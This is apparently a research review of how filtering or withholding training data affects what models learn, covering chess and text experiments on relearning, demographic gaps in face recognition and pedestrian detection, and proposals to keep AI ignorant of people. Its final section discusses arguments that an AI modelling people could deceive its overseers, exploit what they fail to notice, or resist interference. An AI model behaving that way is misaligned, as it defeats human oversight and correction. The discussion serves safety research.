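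Small models did better when trained on filtered text. Models with at least 330 million parameters predicted clean English text best when trained on the unfiltered sample, given enough passes through the data. Large models even benefited from extra pages whose words the researchers had shuffled. Mohri and colleagues explain that "France" and "Paris" still occur together in a shuffled sentence about the French capital, which is some evidence that the two are connected.

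This is only indirect evidence about removing a subject. The filtered samples were much smaller, so the models trained on them repeated the same text many more times, and the full sample's advantage comes partly from having more text. O'Brien and colleagues removed less than a tenth of their documents and saw almost no loss of general ability. The scale also differs. Mohri and colleagues estimate that leaving all of Common Crawl unfiltered might become the best choice at around 10³⁰ computing operations, roughly 30 million times what O'Brien and colleagues used for one model. Mohri and colleagues also didn't measure how their models behaved, so their result doesn't confirm that toxic text makes models easier to control.

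If a large model can learn from shuffled pages, it may also learn from the few medical sentences that a filter misses, so subject filters may not keep getting more effective as models grow. Rathi and Radford found that filters became more effective with model size up to 1.8 billion parameters, but they accept that this trend could reverse in models large enough to pick up an ability from a handful of examples.

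## How much the remaining data teaches about what was withheld

Even a perfect filter leaves related material in the training data. If someone removed every sentence about fever, sentences about sweating, cold cloths and worried parents would remain, and a model might learn part of the missing subject from those. Marosi and Antal (2026), in *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models*, measured how large that part can be, mostly in chess, where a program can check exactly which moves are legal.

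### Chess without check

A king is in check when an enemy piece attacks it. The only legal moves are then to move the king to safety, capture the attacker or put a piece in between. Check occurs on about 7% of the boards in the online games the researchers used. Without being given the rules, their models learn to predict the next move in a game, much as a language model predicts the next word.

The researchers withheld check in two ways:

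- The *no-check models* trained only on games in which no check ever occurs, about 9% of the collection.
- The *masked models* read all the games, but their training skipped the prediction of replies to check. Rathi and Radford's loss masking did the same with medical words.

They compared both with *ordinary models* that were about equally good at predicting the rest of the data.

The no-check models were then tested on the first check in each of about 1,700 new games. Among the legal replies, they ranked the player's actual move highest in 65 to 68% of cases, depending on the model's size. Ordinary models did so in 68 to 71%. Always picking the most common reply in the training games would have been right about 41% of the time.

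This test helps the models a great deal because it compares only legal replies, which excludes every move that leaves the king under attack. Without that restriction, a masked model with 64 million parameters put 48% of its probability on moves that would have been legal if the king were not in check, compared with 2% for the ordinary model. So the masked model was good at choosing between legal replies but often failed to get the king out of check.

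The no-check models had still learned some of the rule. The researchers compared the same two moves on pairs of boards where the legal move on one board was the illegal move on the other. A model that ignored the board would prefer the same move both times and never get both boards right. The no-check models got both right in 65% of pairs at the smallest size and 78% at the largest, compared with 93 to 97% for ordinary models.

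They probably learned this from positions without a check, since players may never move the king onto an attacked square or move away a piece that shields the king. When the researchers also masked such positions, their estimate of what the remaining data contributed fell by 63%. Masking random positions lowered it by only 19% or 33%, depending on how many they masked.

The models also learned about check in a rather piecemeal way. The researchers trained the smallest no-check model on 3,072 examples of replies to a knight's check, which no piece can block because knights jump. On new knight checks, the probability it gave to legal moves rose from 57% to 90%. On checks where blocking was the only legal reply, that probability fell from 39% to 35%, and training on the same number of ordinary moves had the same effect. Training on examples of blocking raised it to 89%. The researchers did only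 one training run for each kind of example, but the model seems to have learned a different reply for each situation instead of one rule that covers them all.

### A formula for the deficit

Marosi and Antal also derived a formula for how far a model falls behind when it is trained on only some of a skill's examples. The formula uses odds. If a model gives legal moves nine times as much probability as moves that leave the king under attack, its odds are 9.

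Suppose training keeps a share f of the examples. The derivation assumes that the model's prediction is a weighted average of what those examples teach and what the rest of the data teaches. The odds then lie on a straight line between those of a model with all the examples and those of a model with none:

odds(f) = f · odds(1) + (1 − f) · odds(0)

Let t be the support that the rest of the data gives, measured in units of what the skill's own examples add. It is defined by t / (1 + t) = odds(0) / odds(1). Dividing the first equation by odds(1) and taking the natural logarithm gives the deficit in log odds:

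ln(odds(f) / odds(1)) = ln((f + t) / (1 + t))

The deficit is zero when the model has all the examples, because f is then 1. With no examples and no support, the odds of a legal move would be zero. In the chess models, t was about 0.15 early in training and about 0.014 later, when the models predicted the rest of the games much better. The table shows the deficits calculated from these two values.

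| Share of examples kept | Deficit at t = 0.15 | Deficit at t = 0.014 |
|---|---|---|
| None | −2.04 | −4.28 |
| 10% | −1.53 | −2.19 |
| 30% | −0.94 | −1.17 |

A deficit of −2.04 means the odds of a legal move are about one-eighth of an ordinary model's, and −4.28 means they are about 1/72. Keeping even 30% of the examples prevents most of the later widening of the deficit.

The gap widens even though models trained without the examples keep improving. Over this stretch of training, their overall odds of a legal reply grew about 1.5-fold, while those of ordinary models grew fivefold. General progress helps both, but it helps ordinary models more, presumably because they learn from the examples how to use what they know about attacked squares when the king is in check.

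The formula describes a single position. A score for a whole test combines easy and hard positions, and it changes only 0.55 to 0.67 times as much. This roughly reconciles the table with the growth figures. The deficit in the table's top row widens by 2.24, while fivefold and 1.5-fold growth differ by 1.2 in log odds, which is about 0.54 times as much.

After allowing for this, the formula's typical error was 0.04 for 15 small chess models that had kept between 5% and 70% of the examples. It did worse on other skills, where without adjustment it missed by 0.26 to 0.80 for five and by 1.7 for one that involved closing brackets. The researchers had to fit corrections to each skill, so outside chess the formula describes the general pattern better than it predicts exact deficits.

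### Why relearning gets cheaper

The researchers also put the withheld examples back at different points in training. They counted how many further tokens a masked model needed to give legal moves a 60% probability in check, and compared this with the number a new model of the same size needed from scratch. Starting from the most advanced checkpoint of each training run, the masked models needed between 0.10% and 0.78% as many tokens as the new models. These figures leave out 50 preparatory steps, which restart the training procedure and contain none of the withheld examples. Counting those steps raises the range to between 3.1% and 7.5%.

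As training continues, the masked model falls further behind an ordinary model at the same stage and gets further ahead of a new model that has learned nothing. The deficit is measured against the ordinary model and relearning speed against the new one, so the masked model's deficit can grow even as it becomes quicker to catch up.

The missing part of the skill can also be quite small. After the withheld examples were put back into the training data, the first million tokens moved a third of the 64-million-parameter model's probability away from moves that ignore the check. A million tokens is 0.9% of what a new model needed to reach the target. The model's ranking of the legal replies did not change, so the examples taught it to deal with the check but hardly improved its choice between legal moves.

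A low score is a poor guide to how close a model is to acquiring a skill. For pairs of models that scored near the bottom, their scores predicted which would need less training to relearn the skill only 53% of the time, barely better than chance. The score an ordinary model would have at the same stage predicted this 85% of the time. For each unit of log odds by which the ordinary model exceeded the target, relearning took about a tenth as much training in chess and web text, and about a quarter as much for molecules.

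A trained model might learn any rule faster than a new one, even if its training taught it nothing about the withheld skill. To test this, the researchers made a rule of equal difficulty by scrambling the names of the moves in every reply to check. The scramble was always the same, so each position still had a definite answer, but it was no longer the move that saved the king. New models learned the true and scrambled rules about equally fast. The masked models needed 2.4 to 16 times as many tokens for the scrambled rule as for the true one. Much of their advantage on the true rule therefore came from what the remaining games had taught them about chess.

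### Rings, capitals and Rust

In one experiment with molecules, a model seemed to learn almost nothing from the remaining data about what was withheld. Chemists can write a molecule as a line of text in which a matching pair of digits marks the atoms where a ring opens and closes. Cyclohexane, a ring of six carbon atoms, is C1CCCCC1. Marosi and Antal trained a model without having it predict the closing digits. Where a ring should have closed, it gave the right digit a probability of 0.0004 and usually predicted another atom.

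Two training steps after the closing digits returned, the probability was 36%. Those steps covered about 65,000 tokens, including about 3,400 closing digits if they appeared at their usual frequency. The model had read closing digits all along as part of the text, so it had probably learned to keep track of rings and only lacked training in how to close them. A model that had never read a closing digit might have needed longer.

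The researchers also tested models with seven billion parameters on ordinary text. In one test, they masked the name of a country's capital wherever it appeared within 128 tokens after the country's name. The modest target was a 20% probability for the right capital among 102 possible answers. Models trained with the masked names ended at 33% and 39%.

When the names returned at the last of six checkpoints, two separately trained models reached the target with 1.8% and 1.1% of the tokens that a new model needed. From the two checkpoints before that, they needed between 11% and 22%. From the three earliest, neither model reached the target even with more than a third of the new model's tokens.

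The researchers also gave each country another country's capital. From the last checkpoint, learning these false pairs took 12 times as many tokens as learning the true ones, but from scratch it took only 1.3 times as many. So the model had already learned something about which city belongs to which country, perhaps from passages that named the city before the country or long after it.

In another test, the researchers removed 97% of the text about the programming language Rust. The filtered model predicted Rust terms correctly 52% of the time, compared with 76% for an unfiltered one. When it continued training on unfiltered text, it closed half of that gap with 2.1% of the tokens that the unfiltered model had needed to reach the same accuracy. That figure understates how much Rust text the filtered model needed, because it excludes the 3% that the filter had left in. With that text included,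 the model needed 28% as much Rust text as the unfiltered one.

A cleaner test used 12 smaller models trained without any documents about either Rust, astronomy or Chinese. Eleven of them closed half the gap with 1.9% to 7.5% of the relevant text an unfiltered model needed.

The filtered model's ability to write Rust programs recovered more slowly than its ability to predict Rust terms. At first, 18% of its programs compiled (were valid enough for a computer to translate and run), compared with 45% of the unfiltered model's. After both models trained on another 500 million tokens, the figures were 37% and 41%. Only 6% of the filtered model's programs and 8% of the unfiltered model's did the assigned task. The large Rust experiment had only one model of each kind.

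### Never learned or unlearned

Developers can also train a model on all the data and remove a skill afterwards. Marosi and Antal did this to ordinary chess models, either by continuing their training on data without replies to check or by training them directly against the skill. When they restored the examples, models that had never learned the skill needed 5 to 20 times as many tokens to learn it as models that had lost it needed to relearn it, even when both started from the same score.

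A model can also regain a lost skill without seeing new examples of it. Some models that had been trained against escaping check recovered the skill within 12 steps of further training that contained no replies to check. Their score, which is the probability they gave to legal escapes as a share of the total for legal escapes and moves that left the king under attack, reached 81 to 91%. The score of models that had never learned the skill moved by less than three percentage points. This fits O'Brien and colleagues' finding that models resist tampering better when knowledge is filtered out of their training data than when it is suppressed after training.

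The advantage of never having learned a skill varied. Models that had never learned to close rings in molecules needed 4 to 11 times as many tokens to learn the skill as models that had lost it needed to relearn it. For matching verbs to subjects in web text, the ratio was only 0.8 to 2.7, but the models in which that skill had been targeted for removal were still better at it than models that had never learned it.

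Even filtering may withstand only a fairly short attack. O'Brien and colleagues tested their filtered models with 300 million tokens of further training, about 0.055% of what the models had already trained on. The large Rust model closed nine-tenths of its accuracy gap with a similar number of tokens, 341 million, but that was about a tenth of its earlier training.

### A rare English construction

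English speakers accept "a beautiful five days", even though "a" normally goes with a singular noun. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) removed all 2,448 sentences in which they detected this construction from the 100-million-word BabyLM corpus. They repeated other sentences to keep the amount of text the same.

They then tested whether models rated such phrases above four faulty versions, such as one with the adjective and number swapped ("a five beautiful days") and one without the article. A model had to rate the correct phrase above all four, so guessing on each comparison would score 6.25%. Models trained on the full corpus scored about 70%, and models trained without the construction scored 47%. Like people, even the second group gave lower ratings to phrases such as "a blue five pencils", where the adjective describes each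 pencil separately.

The search may have missed some examples. To see whether this could explain the result, the researchers replaced 300 of the original sentences with versions in the wrong word order, far more than they thought the search had missed. This hardly changed the models' scores on either word order, so a few missed examples probably don't explain the 47%.

Related phrases seem to explain more of what the models learned about the missing construction. Phrases such as "a few days" and sentences such as "five miles is a long way" also treat a plural quantity as a single thing. When the researchers removed these from the training data too, the models gave the missing construction a clearly lower probability. Removing a larger amount of random text had less effect. Removing phrases such as "the beautiful five days" made almost no difference, although they look most like the missing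 construction.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, looked for helpful sentences without guessing in advance which ones would help. They used *influence functions*, which estimate how a trained model's preferences would change if one training sentence counted for more. For each of 15 grammatical patterns, they selected the 60,000 most helpful sentences that didn't contain the pattern (about 2.5% of the corpus) and trained new models without them. Accuracy always fell more than when they removed similar sentences at random, by a median of about 12 percentage points. For the five patterns common enough to compare, removing these sentences also did more harm than removing 60,000 sentences that did contain the pattern.

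The evidence is mixed on how much models can learn about a withheld pattern from the remaining data. *Under the Influence* (2026) questions whether models that succeed after filtering have really generalised. It cites an experiment in which Oba and colleagues added made-up words to the training text. Models learned how to use these words from sentences that showed the tested pattern, but not from related sentences. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) found that direct examples had a limited effect, which varied with the pattern and the type of model.

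These studies tested grammar, and meaning may be harder to learn indirectly. *Unpacking Let Alone* (Scivetti, Aoyama and colleagues, 2025) examined sentences such as "I couldn't afford the red sunglasses, let alone the black ones". "Let alone" appears fewer than 300 times in the same corpus. Models trained without it or three similar phrases, such as "much less", still scored 92 to 98% on three tests of where it can be used. When the researchers removed every sentence containing the word "let", two of those scores fell to 6% or below. The models had apparently learned much of the phrase's grammar from its separate words.

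In the test of meaning, models had to judge which sunglasses cost more. Even those trained on the full corpus scored only 4.9%, where chance was 25%. The score is probably so low because a model had to answer correctly with the colours in both orders, and one that always favours the same colour gets only one order right. GPT-4.1, a much larger model, scored 94%, although the researchers asked it the question directly. The small models' failure therefore has little to do with filtering. They had examples of the phrase and learned where to put it, but not what follows from it.

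### A city without a name

A model may also combine hints from many separate documents. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 on statements of the distance and direction between known cities and a place called only "City 50337". Identifying the place required combining several statements. One distance puts it somewhere on a circle around a known city, a second usually leaves two candidates, and a third shows which of them is right.

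The researchers used five such places, including Paris, Tokyo and Lagos, with about 5,000 statements for each. All the known cities were at least 2,000 kilometres away, and the distances included small random errors. When asked which city the code stood for, the models gave the right answer 56% of the time on average. They could also connect the code with other facts about the city, giving the correct local food a 57% probability when the alternatives came from neighbouring countries. When the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in the prompt instead of training the model on them, GPT-3.5 essentially failed.

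The fine-tuning data withheld only the link between the code and the city. GPT-3.5 had already learned from pretraining where Paris is and what people eat there. The researchers also found that models were unreliable at inferring withheld information and struggled with more complicated hidden patterns. They thought the models of the time were unlikely to piece together dangerous knowledge this way.

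Later work found broader effects of narrow training. *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning* (2025) describes an experiment in which models trained to choose risky options could describe themselves as risky. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another in which training a model to give nineteenth-century bird names made it behave in general as if it came from that century. Here too, the model had presumably learned about the nineteenth century during pretraining, and the bird names only prompted it to use that knowledge.

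### From check to people

None of these experiments withheld anything as broad as the concept of a person. Removing replies to check left about 93% of the boards, all governed by the same rules. A text filter that removed only sentences mentioning people would leave sentences about wages, apologies and bedtimes. A model could learn a great deal about people from these, so the support t could be large. Removing them as well would leave little text to train on, so t could be small and the model would be much weaker.

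People are easier to remove from photographs. Pretraining on PASS, a dataset of photographs without people, still helped a network learn to find elbows and knees from few labelled examples. This resembles the chess result, where relearning took little training. But Asano and colleagues had no equivalent of the scrambled rule, so their network may have been good at learning to find points on any kind of object.

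The concept also consists of several abilities, and each probably has its own t. Pictures of animals and clothes may help a model recognise a human body, but they are unlikely to teach it that a man will look for his keys where he left them. A model that learns one ability may not learn the others. The chess model, for example, learned to answer knight checks but still failed to block other attacks. The results for "let alone" suggest that a model might also write correct sentences about people without drawing the right conclusions from them.

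Inference from scattered hints would also be harder. A model might work out from enough photographs of doors, chairs and staircases that something between one and two metres tall uses them. GPT-3.5 could match the distances it was given to a city it had already learned about, but a model trained on data without people would not have learned about any creature it could match to these objects.

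## People whom the data leaves out

Someone who collects data by filming streets on weekday mornings records many commuters and few children. A model trained on such data can learn a concept of a human being that fits only some humans.

### How an average can hide a group

Training adjusts a model to reduce its average error over all the examples. If a share p of the examples shows a rare group, then

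average error = (1 − p) · error on the common group + p · error on the rare group

Suppose a pedestrian detector learns from pictures of 9,500 adults and 500 children, so p is 0.05. The table uses invented numbers to compare two versions of the detector that training might produce.

| | Adults missed | Children missed | Average error | Average if both groups counted equally |
|---|---|---|---|---|
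| Version A | 2% (190) | 30% (150) | 3.40% | 16% |
| Version B | 3% (285) | 12% (60) | 3.45% | 7.5% |

Training favours version A because it misses five fewer people in total, although it misses 90 more children. Lowering the error on adults by one percentage point improves the average as much as lowering the error on children by 19 points. Real training uses a smoother measure of error than a count of misses, but averages that measure the same way.

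A larger network may have enough capacity to do well on both groups, which would remove this trade-off. But 500 children may also be too few to learn from. If none of them uses a wheelchair or wears a Halloween costume, the network could detect all 500 and still miss a child who does.

*Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), which compares eight pedestrian detection methods, cites earlier studies in which detectors missed children more often than adults, and people with darker skin more often than people with lighter skin. Rarity in the training data may be one cause, but children are also shorter, so they cover fewer pixels and a parked car hides them more easily. The paper therefore also examines whether differences between groups persist among pedestrians who appear at a similar size.

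### Gender Shades

Buolamwini and Gebru (2018), in *Gender Shades*, tested three commercial products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, that label a face as male or female. Existing test sets could hardly have revealed that a product mislabelled darker-skinned women. One of them, the US government's IJB-A, contained 500 people, of whom 22 (4.4%) were darker-skinned women. A product could have mislabelled all 22 and still scored 95.6%.

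Buolamwini and Gebru collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist rated each person's skin type on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, which doctors use to assess the risk of skin cancer. The researchers counted the first three types as lighter and the other three as darker. The table shows the error rates.

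| Product | Everyone | Darker women | Darker men | Lighter women | Lighter men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3% | 20.8% | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Face++ | 10.0% | 34.5% | 0.7% | 6.0% | 0.8% |
| IBM | 12.1% | 34.7% | 12.0% | 7.1% | 0.3% |

The Face++ figure for lighter-skinned women is probably a misprint, since the paper's rate for all lighter-skinned people implies that it should be almost 10%. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the people in the test but accounted for at least 61% of each product's errors.

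The portraits from Africa varied more in pose and quality than those from Europe, which might have explained the difference. So Buolamwini and Gebru looked separately at the South African portraits, which had consistent lighting and included many people of both skin groups. Microsoft's product made mistakes there only on darker-skinned women, mislabelling 23.8% of them.

Gaps in the training data are a plausible cause, but none of the companies said what data it had used. Skin colour alone can't explain the errors, because Face++ did as well on darker-skinned men as on lighter-skinned men. Buolamwini and Gebru suggest that the training data may have lacked certain face shapes, or certain ways of presenting as a man or a woman, that often go with darker skin. The errors concern only one part of the concept of a human being, since a product that labels a woman as a man may still recognise her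 as a person.

Raji and Buolamwini repeated the test in August 2018 (*Actionable Auditing*, 2019). All three companies had released new versions, and their error rates on darker-skinned women had fallen by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points. Two companies that the first audit had not covered did much worse. Amazon's product mislabelled 31.4% of darker-skinned women and Kairos's 22.5%, although their overall error rates were only 8.7% and 6.6%. As an article in *Communications of the ACM* points out, the improvements show that companies could reduce the bias, but don't prove that the first audit caused them to do so.

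### Searching for a suspect

Errors matter more when police use an algorithm to look for suspects. British police compare pictures of unknown people, such as stills from security cameras, with about 19 million photographs of people in custody. The National Physical Laboratory tested their algorithm. According to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025), it found the right person in over 99% of searches if the database contained that person. But in some circumstances it was more likely to return wrong matches for some demographic groups.

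Eastern Eye's *Home Office admits tech bias as facial recognition checks fail minorities* reports how often a search at a less strict setting returns a match for somebody who is not in the database. The rate was 0.04% for white people, 4% for Asian people, 5.5% for black people and 9.9% for black women.

A face search typically returns every photograph that is more similar to the searched picture than a set threshold. If an algorithm represents different black women as more alike than different white men, then at the same threshold a search for a black woman will return more photographs of other people. Too few black women in the training data could cause this, but the Home Office summary doesn't describe the algorithm's training data. Guy and colleagues' networks, trained only on white adults, showed a similar pattern, becoming much better at telling adults apart than at telling infants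 apart.

A stricter threshold can reduce false matches without any new data, though it may also lose some true ones. Liberty Investigates' *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* reports that police forces successfully opposed a measure to reduce the bias because the more accurate version produced fewer potential suspects. So part of the problem was how the police chose to use the algorithm. The Home Office has since bought another algorithm, which it says can run at settings with no significant differences between groups.

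### A woman pushing a bicycle

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report reconstructs what the driving system did in the seconds before the crash. The system could classify an object as a vehicle, a pedestrian, a bicyclist or "other". It then predicted the object's path from its type and its previous positions.

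| Seconds before impact | Classification | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's way |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternately vehicle and other | Alternately standing still and along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's lane |
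| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane |

Each time the system reclassified the woman walking across the road, it discarded her previous positions. It then relied on general assumptions, for example that an unknown object stays where it is and a vehicle follows its lane, none of which described her movement.

The system planned to steer around her 1.5 seconds before impact, but at 1.2 seconds this was no longer possible, and avoiding her would have required harder braking than Uber allowed. The system then delayed braking for one second, which Uber intended as a precaution against false alarms. After the delay, it sounded an alert and started a plan to slow down gradually, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. The car hit her at 39 miles per hour.

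Much of this resulted from design choices, including discarding her positions and delaying the brakes. The NTSB found that the system never classified her as a pedestrian because she was not at a marked crossing and the design did not account for people who cross elsewhere. According to the same report, the system could predict such a crossing for an object it kept classifying as a pedestrian, so the omission may have been mainly in the classification.

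Uber's system also switched off Volvo's emergency braking. In Volvo's simulations, which assumed ideal sensors, that braking prevented the collision in 17 of 20 variations and cut the speed to under 10 miles per hour in the rest. The car's operator, who was supposed to watch the road, was streaming a television show on her phone. The NTSB concluded that she would probably have had time to avoid the crash if she had been paying attention.

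The changing classifications could also reflect a gap in the training data. A person walking beside a bicycle at night looks partly like a cyclist, and the data may have contained few such people. Pedestrians were rare on that stretch of road. A one-day count found 66, even with a musical event nearby, while the northbound lanes carried about 16,800 vehicles a day. But the NTSB attributes the errors to the system's rules, not its training examples, so a data gap is only a possibility. When Uber simulated the crash with software from September 2018, the system classified the woman correctly 4.5 seconds before impact. Uber had made numerous changes by then, so the simulation doesn't show whether a data gap contributed to the original errors.

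The system could have avoided her without the concept of a person. It had tracked her for more than five seconds, and if it had kept her earlier positions each time it changed her label, it might have predicted that she would enter the car's lane. The concept would have helped too, since someone pushing a bicycle across a road will probably continue to the other side.

### Whom text filters remove

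Filters can also remove some groups more than others, as happened with pictures of women in the data for DALL·E 2. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) examined four filters that developers use to clean web text before pretraining. Two are word lists, one of slurs and one of sexual words, and two are classifiers for abusive language, Dolma and HateBERT. The researchers applied all four to sentences from about 100,000 English web documents and compared how often they flagged mentions of different groups. They did not measure who wrote the flagged sentences.

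| Filter | Men | Women | Cisgender people | Transgender people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List of sexual words | 47.3% | 61.4% | 48.5% | 76.8% |
| List of slurs | 6.0% | 6.0% | 5.7% | 3.5% |
| Dolma | 23.5% | 25.5% | 23.0% | 20.5% |
| HateBERT | 0.1% | 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

These rates are so high because, according to the paper, they cover only sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they don't mean that a filter would remove 61% of all sentences about women. But that description of the sample can't be quite right. If every sentence had been flagged by at least one filter, the four rates for men would add up to at least 100%, but they add up to 77%.

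The large differences all come from the list of sexual words, which flags any sentence containing a listed word, regardless of context. That list also flagged 99.3% of sentences mentioning Central Americans, while Dolma flagged 8.1%. A figure this extreme may come from a batch of similar pages, perhaps sexual advertisements that mention nationality.

Two linguistics students then judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. For example, they would have kept a sentence, flagged by the tested systems, that described a drag queen as one of a story's most compelling characters. The 88.5% probably overstates how often the filters are wrong, because the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automatic systems disagreed.

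Stranisci and colleagues also tested three *guardrails*, models that check the prompts a chatbot receives and the answers it gives once it is in use. All three flagged mentions of women more often than mentions of men, and mentions of transgender people more often than mentions of cisgender people. A chatbot could therefore learn less about a group in pretraining and then have more of its answers about that group blocked.

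The researchers didn't train a model on the filtered text, so we don't know what such a model would fail to learn. A filter might leave plenty of news about transgender people but remove much of what they write about their bodies and relationships. A model trained on the rest could have a distorted idea of their lives even if it had read many sentences about them.

### When balanced data helps

An obvious remedy is to balance the data by giving some examples more weight. In the pedestrian example, counting each child 19 times would give both groups equal weight, and training would then favour version B. Version B misses 90 fewer children but 95 more adults, so reweighting moves some of the errors from one group to the other. Reweighting also adds no new examples, so it would do little for a group with only a handful of pictures. OpenAI could use it to make up for the women its filter had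 removed, since many pictures of women remained.

Collecting new examples addresses both problems, and the groups may not need to be equal in size. In Marosi and Antal's chess formula, keeping a tenth of a skill's examples cuts the deficit, measured in log odds, by about half late in training. If learning about groups of people works similarly, which their experiments don't show, adding a modest number of pictures of a missing group could help a great deal.

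Raji and Buolamwini's measurements show that large gaps between groups can shrink within months. But an audit of finished products can't separate the effect of new training pictures from that of other changes, so it doesn't test whether balanced data shrank the gaps.

A larger dataset does not necessarily represent people or places better. *DIG In* (Hall, Ross and colleagues, 2023) compared AI-generated pictures of everyday objects with real photographs from different parts of the world. The generated pictures tended to be less realistic and less varied for Africa and West Asia than for Europe. Naming a region or country in the prompt could make them less varied and more stereotyped.

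One image generator trained on about five billion pictures did worse on realism, variety and fit to the prompt than an earlier version trained on about two billion. The later version's data also excluded explicit material, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the amount of data. Hall and colleagues tested objects, and the results might differ for pictures of people.

Balancing each characteristic separately can still leave a group out. A dataset could be half women and half darker-skinned people but contain no darker-skinned women, if all the women were lighter-skinned and all the men darker-skinned. Developers also can't add a group they haven't thought of unless they find some way to search for gaps. A dataset balanced by age, sex and skin colour might still have no pictures of people pushing bicycles.

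## Proposals to keep an AI ignorant of people or of minds

Some AI safety researchers have proposed deliberately building powerful systems that know as little as possible about people, or at least about how people think. This gap would be much larger than the ones that lead a system to mislabel women or overlook a pedestrian, which developers want to close.

DeepMind's AlphaZero shows that an AI can be very capable and still ignorant of people. It learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself, given the rules but no human games. It plays far better than any person, yet nothing in its training concerned what people want, fear or can be persuaded to do.

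### The case for ignorance

Kumar and Garrabrant argued in *Thoughts on Human Models* (2019) that safety researchers should work more on systems without *human models*. A human model, in their sense, is anything in an AI that represents what people approve of or how they think. Most safety methods rely on such models because human values are hard to write down, so developers have the AI learn them from what people say and do. But an AI trained on approval learns what people approve of after a quick look, which can differ from what they would want on reflection.

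Their main example is an AI that designs a transit system for a new city. Engineers first run it on invented cities, and the designs look good to them. If the AI has no model of the engineers, the designs probably are good. If it has an accurate model of them, it may have found designs that only look good, which may be easier to find than good ones.

Kumar and Garrabrant make this argument in words, but invented numbers show how much it could matter. Suppose 20% of the AI's designs are good and the engineers approve 90% of those. The chance that an approved design is good is then

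0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × b)

where b is the share of bad designs that the engineers approve by mistake. If b is 10%, the chance is 69%. If the AI learns what the engineers look for and b rises to 60%, the chance falls to 27%, although the AI has become no worse at designing transit systems.

Ignorance doesn't remove the problem entirely. If the engineers keep rejecting flawed designs and repairing the AI, they may end up with an AI whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this effect is weaker because it occurs only when somebody inspects and repairs the system, whereas an AI with a human model can tailor its designs to the engineers all the time.

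They also worry about ordinary programming errors. If an AI has a detailed representation of human preferences, a flipped sign in its code might make it pursue what people most dislike. The same mistake in a system that only solves puzzles would probably do less damage. A good psychological model would also help a faulty system predict which of its actions its overseers will fail to notice. And if a system cares about human values, outsiders could try to coerce it by threatening things people value.

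Two further arguments are more speculative. A detailed enough model of a person might itself be able to suffer, and a system that predicts goal-seeking people might develop goal-seeking parts. Kumar and Garrabrant think modelling people raises the second risk only slightly.

### STEM AI

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, describes a version of this idea called *STEM AI*. Developers would train an AI only on abstract problems in science, engineering and mathematics. They would use tools that reveal its internal workings to check that it considers nothing else. Without a complex model of human behaviour, the AI should be much less able to trick people.

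Hubinger doesn't think this would be enough. The best possible problem-solver might still come into conflict with people, since many goals are easier to reach with more resources and without interference. A model that considers only science problems could also build a second model that considers other things. The developers would therefore have to stop the model from pursuing goals at all, or limit it to its immediate task. Keeping people out of the training data might make both easier, since modelling an agent may make the model more like one.

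Such a system could still be very valuable. Hubinger mentions protein folding, nanotechnology and cures for major illnesses. But it could not help researchers make later AI systems safe for people, because its own safety depends on not thinking about people. It might even increase the danger by speeding up the technology for building advanced AI without improving anyone's ability to control it.

A system that cures illnesses, as in the example, can't be completely ignorant of people, because designing medicines requires information about human bodies. Kumar and Garrabrant's arguments are mostly about preferences and psychology, so they are compatible with giving the system this information. Their proposal would mainly withhold one of the five abilities that make up the concept of a human being, the ability to infer what people need, believe and can suffer. Hubinger's safety argument is stricter.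 It depends on the system not thinking about people at all, which is hard to reconcile with curing them.

### Harming what it cannot recognise

A system that cannot recognise people may harm them unintentionally. It might design a cheap industrial process that poisons a river, and its training would give it no reason to treat the poisoning as worse than a change in the river's colour. AlphaZero avoids this problem only because all it can do is choose moves on a board, so its harmlessness is weak evidence that an ignorant system with access to factories would also be harmless.

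Developers could try to limit all of an AI's side effects. Kumar and Garrabrant list such *impact measures* among the methods that need no human model, but add that they make most sense for systems acting directly in the real world, and that such systems are likely to need human models anyway. A limit on all change also applies equally to moving a boulder and moving a sleeping child unless somebody specifies the difference.

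Keeping the system ignorant of people would also make it harder to supervise. If people examine its reasoning and correct it, their corrections give it information about what they notice and dislike. Strict ignorance would therefore rule out much of this supervision, and the supervision might prevent more harm than the ignorance would.

A later paper, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), proposes making AI safe by removing its goals instead of its knowledge. Its "Scientist AI" would explain the world and answer questions. Because people can lie or be misled, the AI would distinguish between a statement being true and somebody having made it. To do this well, it would presumably need to learn a good deal about people, so its safety would have to come from its lack of goals.

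### Wishes and fingerprints

Someone also has to tell an ignorant system what to do. An instruction to carry as many passengers as possible for the least money leaves out heat, noise, crowding and wheelchair access. Systems that learn from people can supply some of what the instruction omits. Kumar and Garrabrant concede that it is hard to see how a machine could turn a vague request into a correct specification without a model of humans. Even with a perfect theorem prover, it would still be unclear how its theorems could make anyone's life better.

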